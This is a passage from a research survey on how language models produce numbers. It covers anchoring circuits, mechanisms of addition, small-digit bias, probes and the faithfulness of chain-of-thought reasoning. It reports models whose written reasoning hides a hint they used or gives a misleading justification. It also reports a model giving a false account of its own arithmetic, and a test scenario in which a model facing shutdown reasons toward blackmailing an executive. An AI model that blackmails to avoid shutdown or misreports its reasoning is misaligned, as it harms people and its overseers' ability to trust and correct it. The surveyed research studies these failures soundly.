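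If low and high anchors share a route, one intervention might reduce the bias from both. Weaker transfer after instruction tuning would be a reason to retest that intervention whenever a developer retrains the model. Owusu and colleagues draw both implications but did not test an intervention.

A circuit also doesn't explain why training produced it. The same connections might carry useful numbers, such as last year's price or a previous measurement, which should affect the answer. An investigator could check by tracing Jhang's pairs of prompts, which attribute the same number to a random source in one prompt and a reliable source in the other. If the same connections carry the number in both cases, blocking them would reduce anchoring but also prevent the model from using evidence.

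## How digits are computed, and why wrong numbers favour small first digits

A circuit analysis can show which connections carry an anchor's influence to the answer, but not how the network turns the numbers in a prompt into the digits it writes. That step is easiest to study in addition, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can change any of its digits. Three studies from 2025 offer different accounts of how language models add.

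### Adding numbers by adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, every number and every answer in the test is a single token. The hidden states for a number a closely fitted a combination of nine functions, which are a itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods:

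a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock that returns to the same position every T steps. Combining the circles with the straight line for a gives a helix. On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
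|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart.

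To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched it into a run with a different first number. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix did less well on division, multiplication and a simple equation, so it probably misses some of the structure that models use for numbers. They also couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles, though they suspect the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The evidence that models represent numbers as a helix is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add by rotation.

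### Separate neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that respond to one digit position in three-digit sums, then replaced their activations with those from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons work independently, copying their activations from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often such swaps produced exactly the intended answer.

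| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These models write a three-digit answer as one token, so the tokenizer doesn't force them to handle the digits separately. But the separation is incomplete. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points, but the probability of the answer with both the tens and the units from the other sum also rose, by 11 points. The groups of neurons are also large. About 60% of the model's MLP neurons in each layer studied belonged to a digit circuit for addition. The published results use whichever selection threshold worked best for each circuit.

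The main experiments avoided sums with carries. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415, which carries a 1 into the tens, into 347 + 231. The model favoured 572 over 582, so these neurons supplied the 2 but not the carry. Some other part of the network presumably handles carrying.

### The method Claude used and the one it reported

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, calculates 36 + 59. They built an approximate copy of the model from more interpretable units, called features, and traced how the features influenced one another and the answer.

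Researchers found that a language model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as near 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to get 9. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as when the model was given only the sum. The explanation was partly right, since the model did use a memorised result for 6 + 9. But the tracing showed a rough estimate instead of carrying and adding the tens.

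The method the model reports is valid and gives 95, so checking its arithmetic would not reveal that the model computed the sum differently. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. Their evidence comes from one sum in one model, and they estimate that their analysis method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

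Models also use these components outside explicit sums. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when Claude predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume, and replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February.

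### Where the accounts conflict

All three accounts describe a separate calculation for the last digit, but they differ on how the model handles the tens. In the helix account, the circle with period 100 handles tens and units together, so carrying needs no extra step. Baeumel and colleagues found neurons for the tens alone, so another mechanism has to handle the carry. Claude instead makes a rough estimate of the whole sum.

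The accounts could each be correct for a different model. Even Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J differ, since the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods working together. A direct comparison would need to test the accounts on the same model, using sums with carries. If the tens neurons get their information from the period-100 circle, changing that circle should change the neurons' activity and also carry the 1.

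Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 for the helix because GPT-J's number representations had strong spikes at those periods. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem with this evidence for the helix, because it found the same spikes in every system it examined, including old word-embedding methods and a simple count of how often each number appears in text.

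They then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer they had trained scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text scored close to 0, even though its spike at period 10 was larger. A spike requires only that the average embedding differs between last digits, but accurate classification also requires those differences to be large compared with the variation among numbers that share a last digit.

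In another experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The transformer's spikes remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The spikes can therefore come from number frequencies alone, without any structure that would help with arithmetic.

This doesn't overturn the helix account, which also rests on interventions. Fu and colleagues found that the last digit was easy to read in existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But their results are a reason for caution when a pattern inside a model matches the statistics of its training data, because the match alone doesn't show that the pattern affects the model's answers.

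### The first-digit law

The main evidence in *Benford's Curse* (2025) includes a match of this kind. The paper investigates whether language models make numerical errors because small digits are more common in their training data. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
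| Share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Benford's law holds approximately for many quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. A town growing at a steady rate shows why. Its population has to double to get from 10,000 to 20,000, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 90,000 to 100,000, so its first digit is 1 for far longer than it is 9.

Digit frequencies in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of text for training language models, closely resemble this distribution. To test whether models' answers are similarly skewed, the experimenters assembled seven types of maths problem, each with over 1,000 examples, and made every digit equally common in the correct answers. All six open models they tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, instead of the expected 10%.

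The skew was much stronger in the first wrong digit, meaning the first digit that differs from the correct answer. For example, if a model writes 5,241 instead of 5,240, the first wrong digit is the final 1. In Mistral-7B, the first wrong digits closely followed Benford's law.

A preference for small digits is one possible cause, but ordinary mistakes could also contribute. The results of multiplication and division tend to follow Benford's law, so a model that correctly multiplied the wrong two numbers would be more likely to get an answer beginning with 1 than with 9, even if it had no preference between digits. The experimenters balanced the digits of the correct answers, but the digits of the wrong answers depend on the mistakes the models make. Comparing the models' first wrong digits with those from a calculator given slightly altered inputs would help test this.

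A simpler test in *Benford's Curse* avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the last number in a list and then double it. It identified the number more accurately when the first digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. In one failure, it chose 1.81, the second-last number, instead of 8.26. The model had not yet calculated anything, so a preference for small digits is a more plausible explanation here.

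### The neurons behind the skew

The experimenters used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to its intermediate states, to find where the preference arises. The digit 1 gained its advantage mainly in the last few layers, where the hidden state's digit preferences followed the output of the MLPs much more closely than that of the attention heads.

They then scored each MLP neuron by how strongly its output favours a given digit over the other nine. Across a model, the digits' total scores had a correlation of 0.949 with their frequencies in the training text. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it covers only ten digits, and any two quantities that fall steadily from small digits to large ones will correlate strongly.

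To test whether the neurons affect the output, the experimenters switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The table averages the results over four types of problem. The paper's accuracy figures for this intervention differ between the main results and the appendix.

| Model | Share of digits that are 1, before → after | Problems corrected | Change in accuracy, main / appendix (points) |
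|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.0% → 10.2% | 0.6% | +0.2 / +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% → 11.0% | 1.0% | −0.3 / −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% → 13.7% | 4.6% | +0.6 / +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4% → 12.5% | 1.7% | +0.1 / −0.1 |

Switching off these neurons reduced the share of 1s in every model but hardly changed accuracy. In Qwen, it corrected 4.6% of the problems but raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so it must also have turned about 4% from right to wrong. Average accuracy across all four models rose by 0.16 points in the main figures and 0.01 in the appendix.

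*Benford's Curse* argues that the corrections are unlikely to be coincidental and are evidence that the preference for 1 causes errors. Some of its examples fit that explanation well. With these neurons switched off, one model stopped copying 14,100 as 14,110. But any small disturbance will correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. The paper does not compare these results with the effect of switching off random neurons, or neurons that favour 7. If those interventions corrected just as many problems, the preference for 1 would not explain the corrections.

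### From training text to error

The evidence that these neurons affect which digits a model writes is much stronger than the evidence that they cause many of its errors. Switching them off changed the digits but left accuracy almost the same.

The connection between the training text and the neurons is weaker still. Olmo-Mix-1124 is training data for OLMo 2, but the neuron and pruning experiments used four models from other developers. Their training text may have a similar skew, but the paper doesn't measure it. The abstract describes the pruning results as causal evidence that digit frequencies in training can carry over into a model's behaviour. The limitations section, however, makes no causal claim about the training data and notes that such a claim would require controlled changes during training.

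The number-replacement experiment of Fu and colleagues shows how to make such a change. An investigator could alter the numbers in a training text until all first digits were equally common, train a small model on the altered text, and compare it with a model trained on the original. If both models favoured small digits, the digit frequencies could not be the main cause.

Favouring small first digits is sometimes correct. If a prompt asks for the population of an unnamed town, 1 is the most likely first digit. The preference is a bias when the prompt determines the answer, as in a sum, or when the quantity doesn't follow Benford's law, as with many percentages.

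Attribution to parts of the prompt could easily miss this bias. If the bias is the same whatever the prompt contains, it affects the answer to the empty prompt as much as the answer to the full one. It is then part of the starting value, and the attribution assigns none of it to any field.

### Reading an estimate before the first digit

The network's state before it writes a number can also reveal much of the distribution the answer will be drawn from. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama 2 7B a list of values and recorded the hidden states at the final comma, just before the model would write the next number. They trained small networks, called probes, on these states to predict the mean and median of 100 sampled answers, as well as the answer the model gives when it always picks the most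 likely token.

Because the answers ranged from fractions to thousands, each probe predicted the order of magnitude separately from the value at that scale:

Order of magnitude m = log₁₀|y|, rounded down

Prediction = Σ P(m) × (scaled value for m) × 10ᵐ

For an answer of 45, m is 1 and the scaled value is 4.5. The sum covers the three most likely orders of magnitude. The probes identified the correct one more than 90% of the time, even though Llama 2 writes one digit at a time and the number's length is not fixed until later.

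Further probes predicted quantiles of the model's answers, which show how spread out they are. On artificial series, the intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's answers contained about 91%. These figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's answers, not whether those answers are accurate forecasts of the series.

Piskorz and colleagues conclude that much of the model's numerical reasoning happens before it writes anything, but the precision of their probes supports a narrower claim. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probes predicted the mean with a mean squared error of 0.006, which is a typical error of about 0.08. That is accurate enough to get close to the first decimal place but not to determine the second. This limited precision is consistent with what Baeumel and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, which also writes numbers one digit at a time. When Gemma was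 computing the first digit of a three-digit sum, many neurons responded to the hundreds and some to the tens, but the researchers identified none that responded to the units.

### The readout as a payoff

Such a probe would be useful for attribution because it predicts the expected value of a whole number in one pass. The gradient direction for expected values described earlier works only when each number is a single token, but a probe also works for numbers that span several tokens. An investigator could take the gradient of the predicted mean at every prompt token, or compare predictions for prompts with different fields. The wheel study's 16 prompts would need 16 passes instead of 1,600 sampled answers (100 per prompt).

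The quantiles would also allow separate attributions for the size of an estimate and its uncertainty:

Effect on the estimate = median with anchor 65 − median with anchor 10

Effect on the spread = interquartile range with anchor 65 − interquartile range with anchor 10

A payoff based on the mean alone would not distinguish an anchor that raises the median and narrows the range from one that only raises the median.

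The first difficulty is precision. An error of 0.08 is 4% of the range from −1 to 1. On a percentage scale, that would be 4 points, more than half of Valencia-Clavijo's headline anchoring shift of 7.17. Some of the error might cancel when the investigator subtracts one prediction from another, but this would need testing.

Probes are also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. On real data, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers when the probe had been trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to it, and 67.7% when it had been trained only on artificial series. Attribution by removal creates this problem because a prompt with missing fields may look nothing like the probe's training data. A change in the readout could then come from the probe's error rather than a change in the model's estimate.

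A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The hidden states contain a lot of information about the series, so the probe may partly be making its own forecast. Gradients through the probe would then explain that forecast rather than the model's. To check, an investigator could change the hidden states in the direction that raises the probe's predicted mean, let the model write its answers, and measure whether the answers rise by the same amount as the prediction.

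Even an accurate probe predicts only the answer the model would give at that point. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, its final number may differ from the one the probe reads at the end of the prompt.

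## What the model's written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out reasoning before they give a number. This text can describe a sensible method that the model didn't use, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did. It still looks like an explanation because it lists considerations and ends with the estimate. One way to check it is to add a possible influence to the prompt, confirm that the addition changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it.

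### The hint test

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with one that favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. Some hints attributed that option to a Stanford professor, to the model itself in an earlier conversation, or to a stolen answer key. The rest used fake metadata, a remark about an automated grader, or the position of the option in the list. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

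Influence rate = switches to the hinted option / all answers given with a hint

Acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledgement / all switches to the hinted option

Average influence rates ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some of the switches may be accidental, since each model answered each version only once and any added text can change an answer. Counting switches to wrong options that the hint did not favour would give a rough estimate of how many were accidental.

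The acknowledgement rates also depend on the judge and the hints. Claude Sonnet 4, Young's main judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches that followed hints in words. Combining pattern matching with three other models gave 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Sonnet's figure was 74.8%, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints explain part of the difference.

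### Mentioned in the reasoning, missing from the answer

A reasoning model writes its final answer separately from its reasoning, and users often read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion study of almost the same cases, Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords related to the hint. In 186 of the 10,506 cases, the hint was the option's position.

| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
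|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

One question was about the percentage of Americans who consider uncensored media very important, and the hint was a claim that a stolen answer key gave option B, 60%. GPT-OSS-120B repeated this claim in its reasoning, then answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its answer that the 60% came from the hint.

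An answer that is only a letter omits the hint, but it also omits every other reason. Young found that such answers were the most common pattern in the models with the largest gaps between reasoning and answer. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. The 55.4% therefore includes both answers with no explanation and answers with a misleading one. In one clear example of a misleading explanation, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a medical question contained evidence for option B, but its answer justified the hinted option D with an argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

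A model's ranking can also reverse depending on whether its reasoning or its answers are examined. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate when Sonnet judged its reasoning, but only 5.3% of its answers contained a keyword. Someone who can read only the answers would rank its acknowledgement rate among the lowest of the 12 models.

### Mentioning a hint and using it

Keywords overstate acknowledgement when they are ordinary words. For the hint about an earlier conversation, one of them is "consistent", which can easily turn up in thousands of words of scientific reasoning. Sonnet applied a stricter test, which asked whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. The two studies give quite different figures for some hints:

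| Hint | Keyword in either text | Reasoning relied on the hint, according to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.6% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | about 83% | 35.5% |
| Stolen answer key | about 83% | 79.4% |

The figures for the stolen answer key nearly agree, probably because words like "unauthorized" and "leaked" rarely appear for any other reason. The models nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion, but in almost half the cases Sonnet did not find that the reasoning relied on it.

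Even the stricter test covers only what the model writes. A model might mention the professor, appear to work through the question independently, and still favour the professor's option at each step. It might also cite the professor for an answer it would have given anyway. Finding out whether a sentence affected the answer requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

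### Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, keep the reasoning up to a chosen point and have the model write the rest again, typically 100 times. Repeating this from just before and just after a sentence shows how that sentence changes the distribution of final answers. Their general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, but doesn't give a direction. For a number, a signed difference is more useful:

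Effect of sentence i = average answer after sentences 1 to i − average answer after sentences 1 to i − 1

In this invented example, a model estimates how many cafés a city has. It writes four sentences and answers 1,800. Each row shows the results of keeping the sentences up to that point and regenerating the rest 100 times.

| Last sentence kept | Answers near 200 | Answers near 2,000 | Average | Effect |
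|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 40 | 920 | – |
| "The city has about 800,000 people." | 59 | 41 | 938 | +18 |
| "There is probably one café per 400 people." | 2 | 98 | 1,964 | +1,026 |
| "That makes 2,000." | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | +36 |
| "Some have closed, so I'll take off 10%." | 0 | 100 | 1,800 | −200 |

The assumption of one café per 400 people matters most because it sets the estimate's order of magnitude. The arithmetic after it is correct, but the text gives no reason for choosing 400 rather than 4,000.

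The +1,026 understates the effect of using a different ratio, because 41 of the 100 runs from just before that sentence used a similar ratio. Macar and colleagues therefore keep only the runs in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning. In this example, the other 59 runs average about 200, so the effect becomes 1,964 − 200 = 1,764.

A deleted idea can also return. If an investigator deletes "That makes 2,000", the model will probably do the division again in its next sentence. Macar and colleagues therefore delete the idea each time it reappears, count how many deletions this takes, and measure the effect in runs where it stays absent.

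They used this method to test whether a motive the model stated affected its decision. In their scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Some of the reasoning that ended in blackmail included statements about the model's own survival. These statements disappeared after about one to four deletions, and removing them completely barely changed the distribution of outcomes. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A model can therefore state a reason that has little effect on its decision.

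The method is expensive. Regenerating a 40-sentence text 100 times from every sentence takes 4,000 runs, before any repeated deletions.

### How an unmentioned influence gets into the text

Suppose the café prompt also contains an irrelevant order number, 5,000, and this raises the share of runs that choose one café per 400 people from 40% to 70%. The average estimate rises from 920 to 1,460. The order number affects the estimate by changing which ratio the model chooses, so no run has to mention it. If an investigator copied the first two sentences of an affected run into a prompt without the order number, the answer would still be near 2,000.

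Macar and colleagues did this kind of transplant with a professor's hint. They used a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied progressively longer parts of it into a prompt without the hint. They generated 100 completions at each length. The share of hinted answers rose as they copied more sentences, usually gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

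They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning reasoning that is real but biased, rather than an excuse invented for a decision already made. The rise alone is weak evidence, since any text that argues for an option should make that option more likely as more of the text is copied. The gradual slope is more informative because it suggests that the hint influenced many small choices, and that the model without the hint did not immediately reject the result. The hint also made the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less frequent.

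Names can have a similar effect. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. Models almost never give a candidate's ethnicity or gender as a reason for such decisions. But the reasoning contained different sentences for Black women's and white men's names, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. That figure comes from a regression that was significant for five of the eight résumés, so it is less secure than a result from changing the sentences directly. It still suggests that the written reasoning can reflect most of a bias without mentioning the ethnicity or gender behind it.

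### Comparing measured and implied effects

A hint test covers one planted influence at a time. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare all the main concepts in a question. They have GPT-4o list the concepts and write versions of the question in which one concept is missing or different. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with an explanation. Each concept then has two scores:

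Measured effect = average divergence between the answers to the changed and original questions

Implied effect = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts. Estimates from fifty answers are noisy, so a statistical model combines information from similar concepts and questions.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man is asking for help with measurements, while the rich man is checking the oven. The question is which of them is generally incompetent, and "Undetermined" is one of the options.

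| Concept | GPT-3.5: measured | GPT-3.5: implied | GPT-4o: measured | GPT-4o: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o has a faithfulness score of −0.34. It almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the men's behaviour. When the question left out the men's wealth, it often chose the one who asked for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72, but its explanations also leave out wealth, which had a substantial effect. A high overall score can therefore hide an important omission, and the scores for individual concepts are more informative.

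On medical questions, the overall scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are imprecise because they cover only 30 questions, and Claude's 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59. For one patient, Claude's explanations always mentioned the vital signs, which had a measured effect of 0.07, and never mentioned her mental state, which had an effect of 0.32.

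For numerical estimates, the change in the answer's expected value would measure a concept's effect better than the divergence, which doesn't reflect how far or in which direction the answer moves. An anchor would count as another concept. Its measured effect would be the change in points, and its implied effect would be the share of explanations that cite it.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

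Reasoning can also fail as an explanation because the model would give the same answer whatever the text contained. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the final answer was still correct, the altered step did not determine it. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

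| Task | Accuracy without the error | Runs that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic multiple choice | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps influenced the answer more when the task was harder for the model. In a separate test on multistep arithmetic, changing a number in the written steps led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of runs. On the easier school problems, the model usually reached the right answer despite the altered number.

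The difference between tasks is more certain than its exact size. Human annotators reviewed a random sample of the hard reasoning cases and found that the error had carried through in 24% of them, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. They found 15% for academic questions and 0% for school maths, so the three tasks stayed in the same order. The arithmetic result is less vulnerable to labelling problems because a program can check the final number.

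In Jia and Mu's statistical model, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation, and the type of error for under 1%. But on multistep arithmetic, false statements in words led to a wrong answer in only 18.6% of runs, 46 percentage points less often than altered numbers did. A step seems to constrain the answer most when the task is hard and the step contains a number that later calculations use.

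Tests that use artificial errors may also understate how much a model depends on its own text. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand, or copied from other reasoning, affected decisions less than sentences the model generated at that point. Some of the altered steps in the maths problems may have had little effect because they didn't fit the surrounding text. The results also vary with training. In a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, the error rates were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the three tasks in the table. Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

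### From multiple choice to free estimates

School maths and multistep arithmetic have free numerical answers, so Jia and Mu's results apply directly to some numbers. But those problems contain everything the model needs to recover from an error, whereas a prompt that asks for the value of a house does not. An early guess at the price per square metre might therefore constrain the answer more than an altered number in a school problem does. Jia and Mu did not test such estimates. Resampling does not require a right answer, and it works on free numbers as long as the investigator can make the model continue from partial text.

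The acknowledgement rates are harder to apply to anchors. A hint recommends an answer, which the model can cite, but a number from a wheel of fortune recommends nothing. Models might therefore acknowledge anchors less often than Young's figures suggest, but this is a guess. Influenced answers are also harder to identify when the model can answer with any number. A switch from option A to the hinted option C is easy to see, but a move from 31% to 36% could be ordinary variation between runs.

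Kraishan comes closest to a direct test with numerical anchors, but did not check whether the models' reasoning mentioned the anchor. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring only slightly, so a model can probably write out an anchor and still be influenced by it almost as much.

Studies of models as judges have developed suitable measures, but for choices and rankings rather than numbers. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swaps labels such as "human" and "LLM" between two responses, then counts how often the verdict changes and how often the written reason mentions the label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also uses placebo labels and finds that irrelevant labels substantially affect judges' rankings and explanations. The experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues would suit a numerical version of these measures, because their judges returned a written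 rationale with every score. An investigator could count how many rationales mention the earlier score.

With numbers, the count has to go together with the size of the shift. Suppose a high anchor raises the average estimate by 8 points over 100 runs, and 20 of the runs mention it. If those 20 average 10 points above the estimate without an anchor and the other 80 average 7.5 points above it, the share of the shift that comes from runs with no mention is

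(0.80 × 7.5) / 8 = 75%

This calculation assumes that both groups would have given the same average estimate without the anchor. The 75% would be wrong if runs that mention numbers tend to produce higher estimates anyway. To check this, the investigator would have to regenerate the reasoning with and without the mention.

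## Forecasts built to show the weight of each piece of evidence

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, and finding the omission takes many extra runs. Another approach makes the weight of each piece of evidence part of the forecast's calculation. The model judges each item separately, and an explicit formula combines the judgments.

### One question about each item

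*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to evidence that an agent has collected from the web. It makes a separate model call for each item of evidence, whereas in the usual design a model reads all the evidence at once and writes a forecast. In each call, the model receives only the question and that item, and rates how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, without giving a forecast.

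A fixed table turns these labels into likelihoods. For questions where several options can be true, strong support means the item would appear with probability 0.85 if the option were true and 0.15 if it were false. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the first number divided by the second, here about 5.7. A ratio above 1 favours the option, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

The calculation starts from a prior, the estimate before any evidence. LEAP computes the prior from past data when a reliable series exists, such as a share price. Otherwise it asks the model for one without showing it any evidence, or uses a neutral starting point. For a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule then gives

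Final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Final log-odds = prior log-odds + ln LR₁ + ln LR₂ + … + ln LRₙ

Suppose the prior is 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and three pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 3, 0.5 and 2. The final odds are 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

| | Likelihood ratio | Contribution in log-odds | Forecast without it | Effect on the forecast (points) |
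|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | −1.39 | – | – |
| Item 1 | 3 | +1.10 | 20.0% | +22.9 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 60.0% | −17.1 |
| Item 3 | 2 | +0.69 | 27.3% | +15.6 |
| All | 3 | −0.29 | – | – |

Removing an item gives an exact new forecast without another call to the model, because the remaining judgments never depended on that item. In log-odds, each item also contributes the same amount whichever other items are present, so its Shapley value, its Banzhaf value and the effect of removing it are all equal. In percentage points, an item's contribution depends on the other items. Items 2 and 3 cancel in log-odds but have effects of −17.1 and +15.6 points, and the effects of all three items add up to 21.3 points although the forecast rose by 22.9. LEAP reports its contributions as changes in the forecast, so they don't have to add up to the total change.

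### Accuracy against one forecast from all the evidence

Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on 347 tasks. Only 157 were forecasting questions, which came from a benchmark called FutureX. The other 190 came from GAIA and BrowseComp, which test whether an agent can find facts. The researchers converted these 190 tasks into questions with a list of options or a numerical answer. Both methods used the same evidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, so a lower score is better.

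| Model | Accuracy, all at once → LEAP | Brier score, all at once → LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% → 64.1% | 0.231 → 0.237 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 62.7% → 65.4% | 0.233 → 0.234 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 59.3% → 61.0% | 0.264 → 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.7% → 68.7% | 0.274 → 0.210 |
| Grok-4.20-Fast | 63.1% → 71.3% | 0.297 → 0.192 |

Part of the gain comes from the prior, which the all-at-once forecast lacked. On a subset of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, giving the all-at-once method the same prior lowered its Brier score from 0.269 to 0.251. Averaging two such forecasts, which used about as many tokens as LEAP, gave 0.250. LEAP scored 0.206 with its prior and 0.281 without it, which is worse than the all-at-once method's original 0.269.

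Murphy (2026) got the opposite result in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. Murphy's agent keeps a written summary of the evidence and a probability, and the model revises both after each search. To test an explicit formula on the same search results, Murphy had a model rate from 0 to 10 how typical each result would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. Murphy then added 0.5 to each rating and used the logarithm of their ratio as the weight of the evidence. For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give ln(8.5/3.5) = +0.89. The table shows Brier scores for 80 questions, converted from the index Murphy reports.

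| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.136 |
| Formula, each search result rated in isolation | 0.136 |
| Formula, condensed results rated in light of earlier evidence | 0.117 |
| The model's own revision of its probability | 0.088 |

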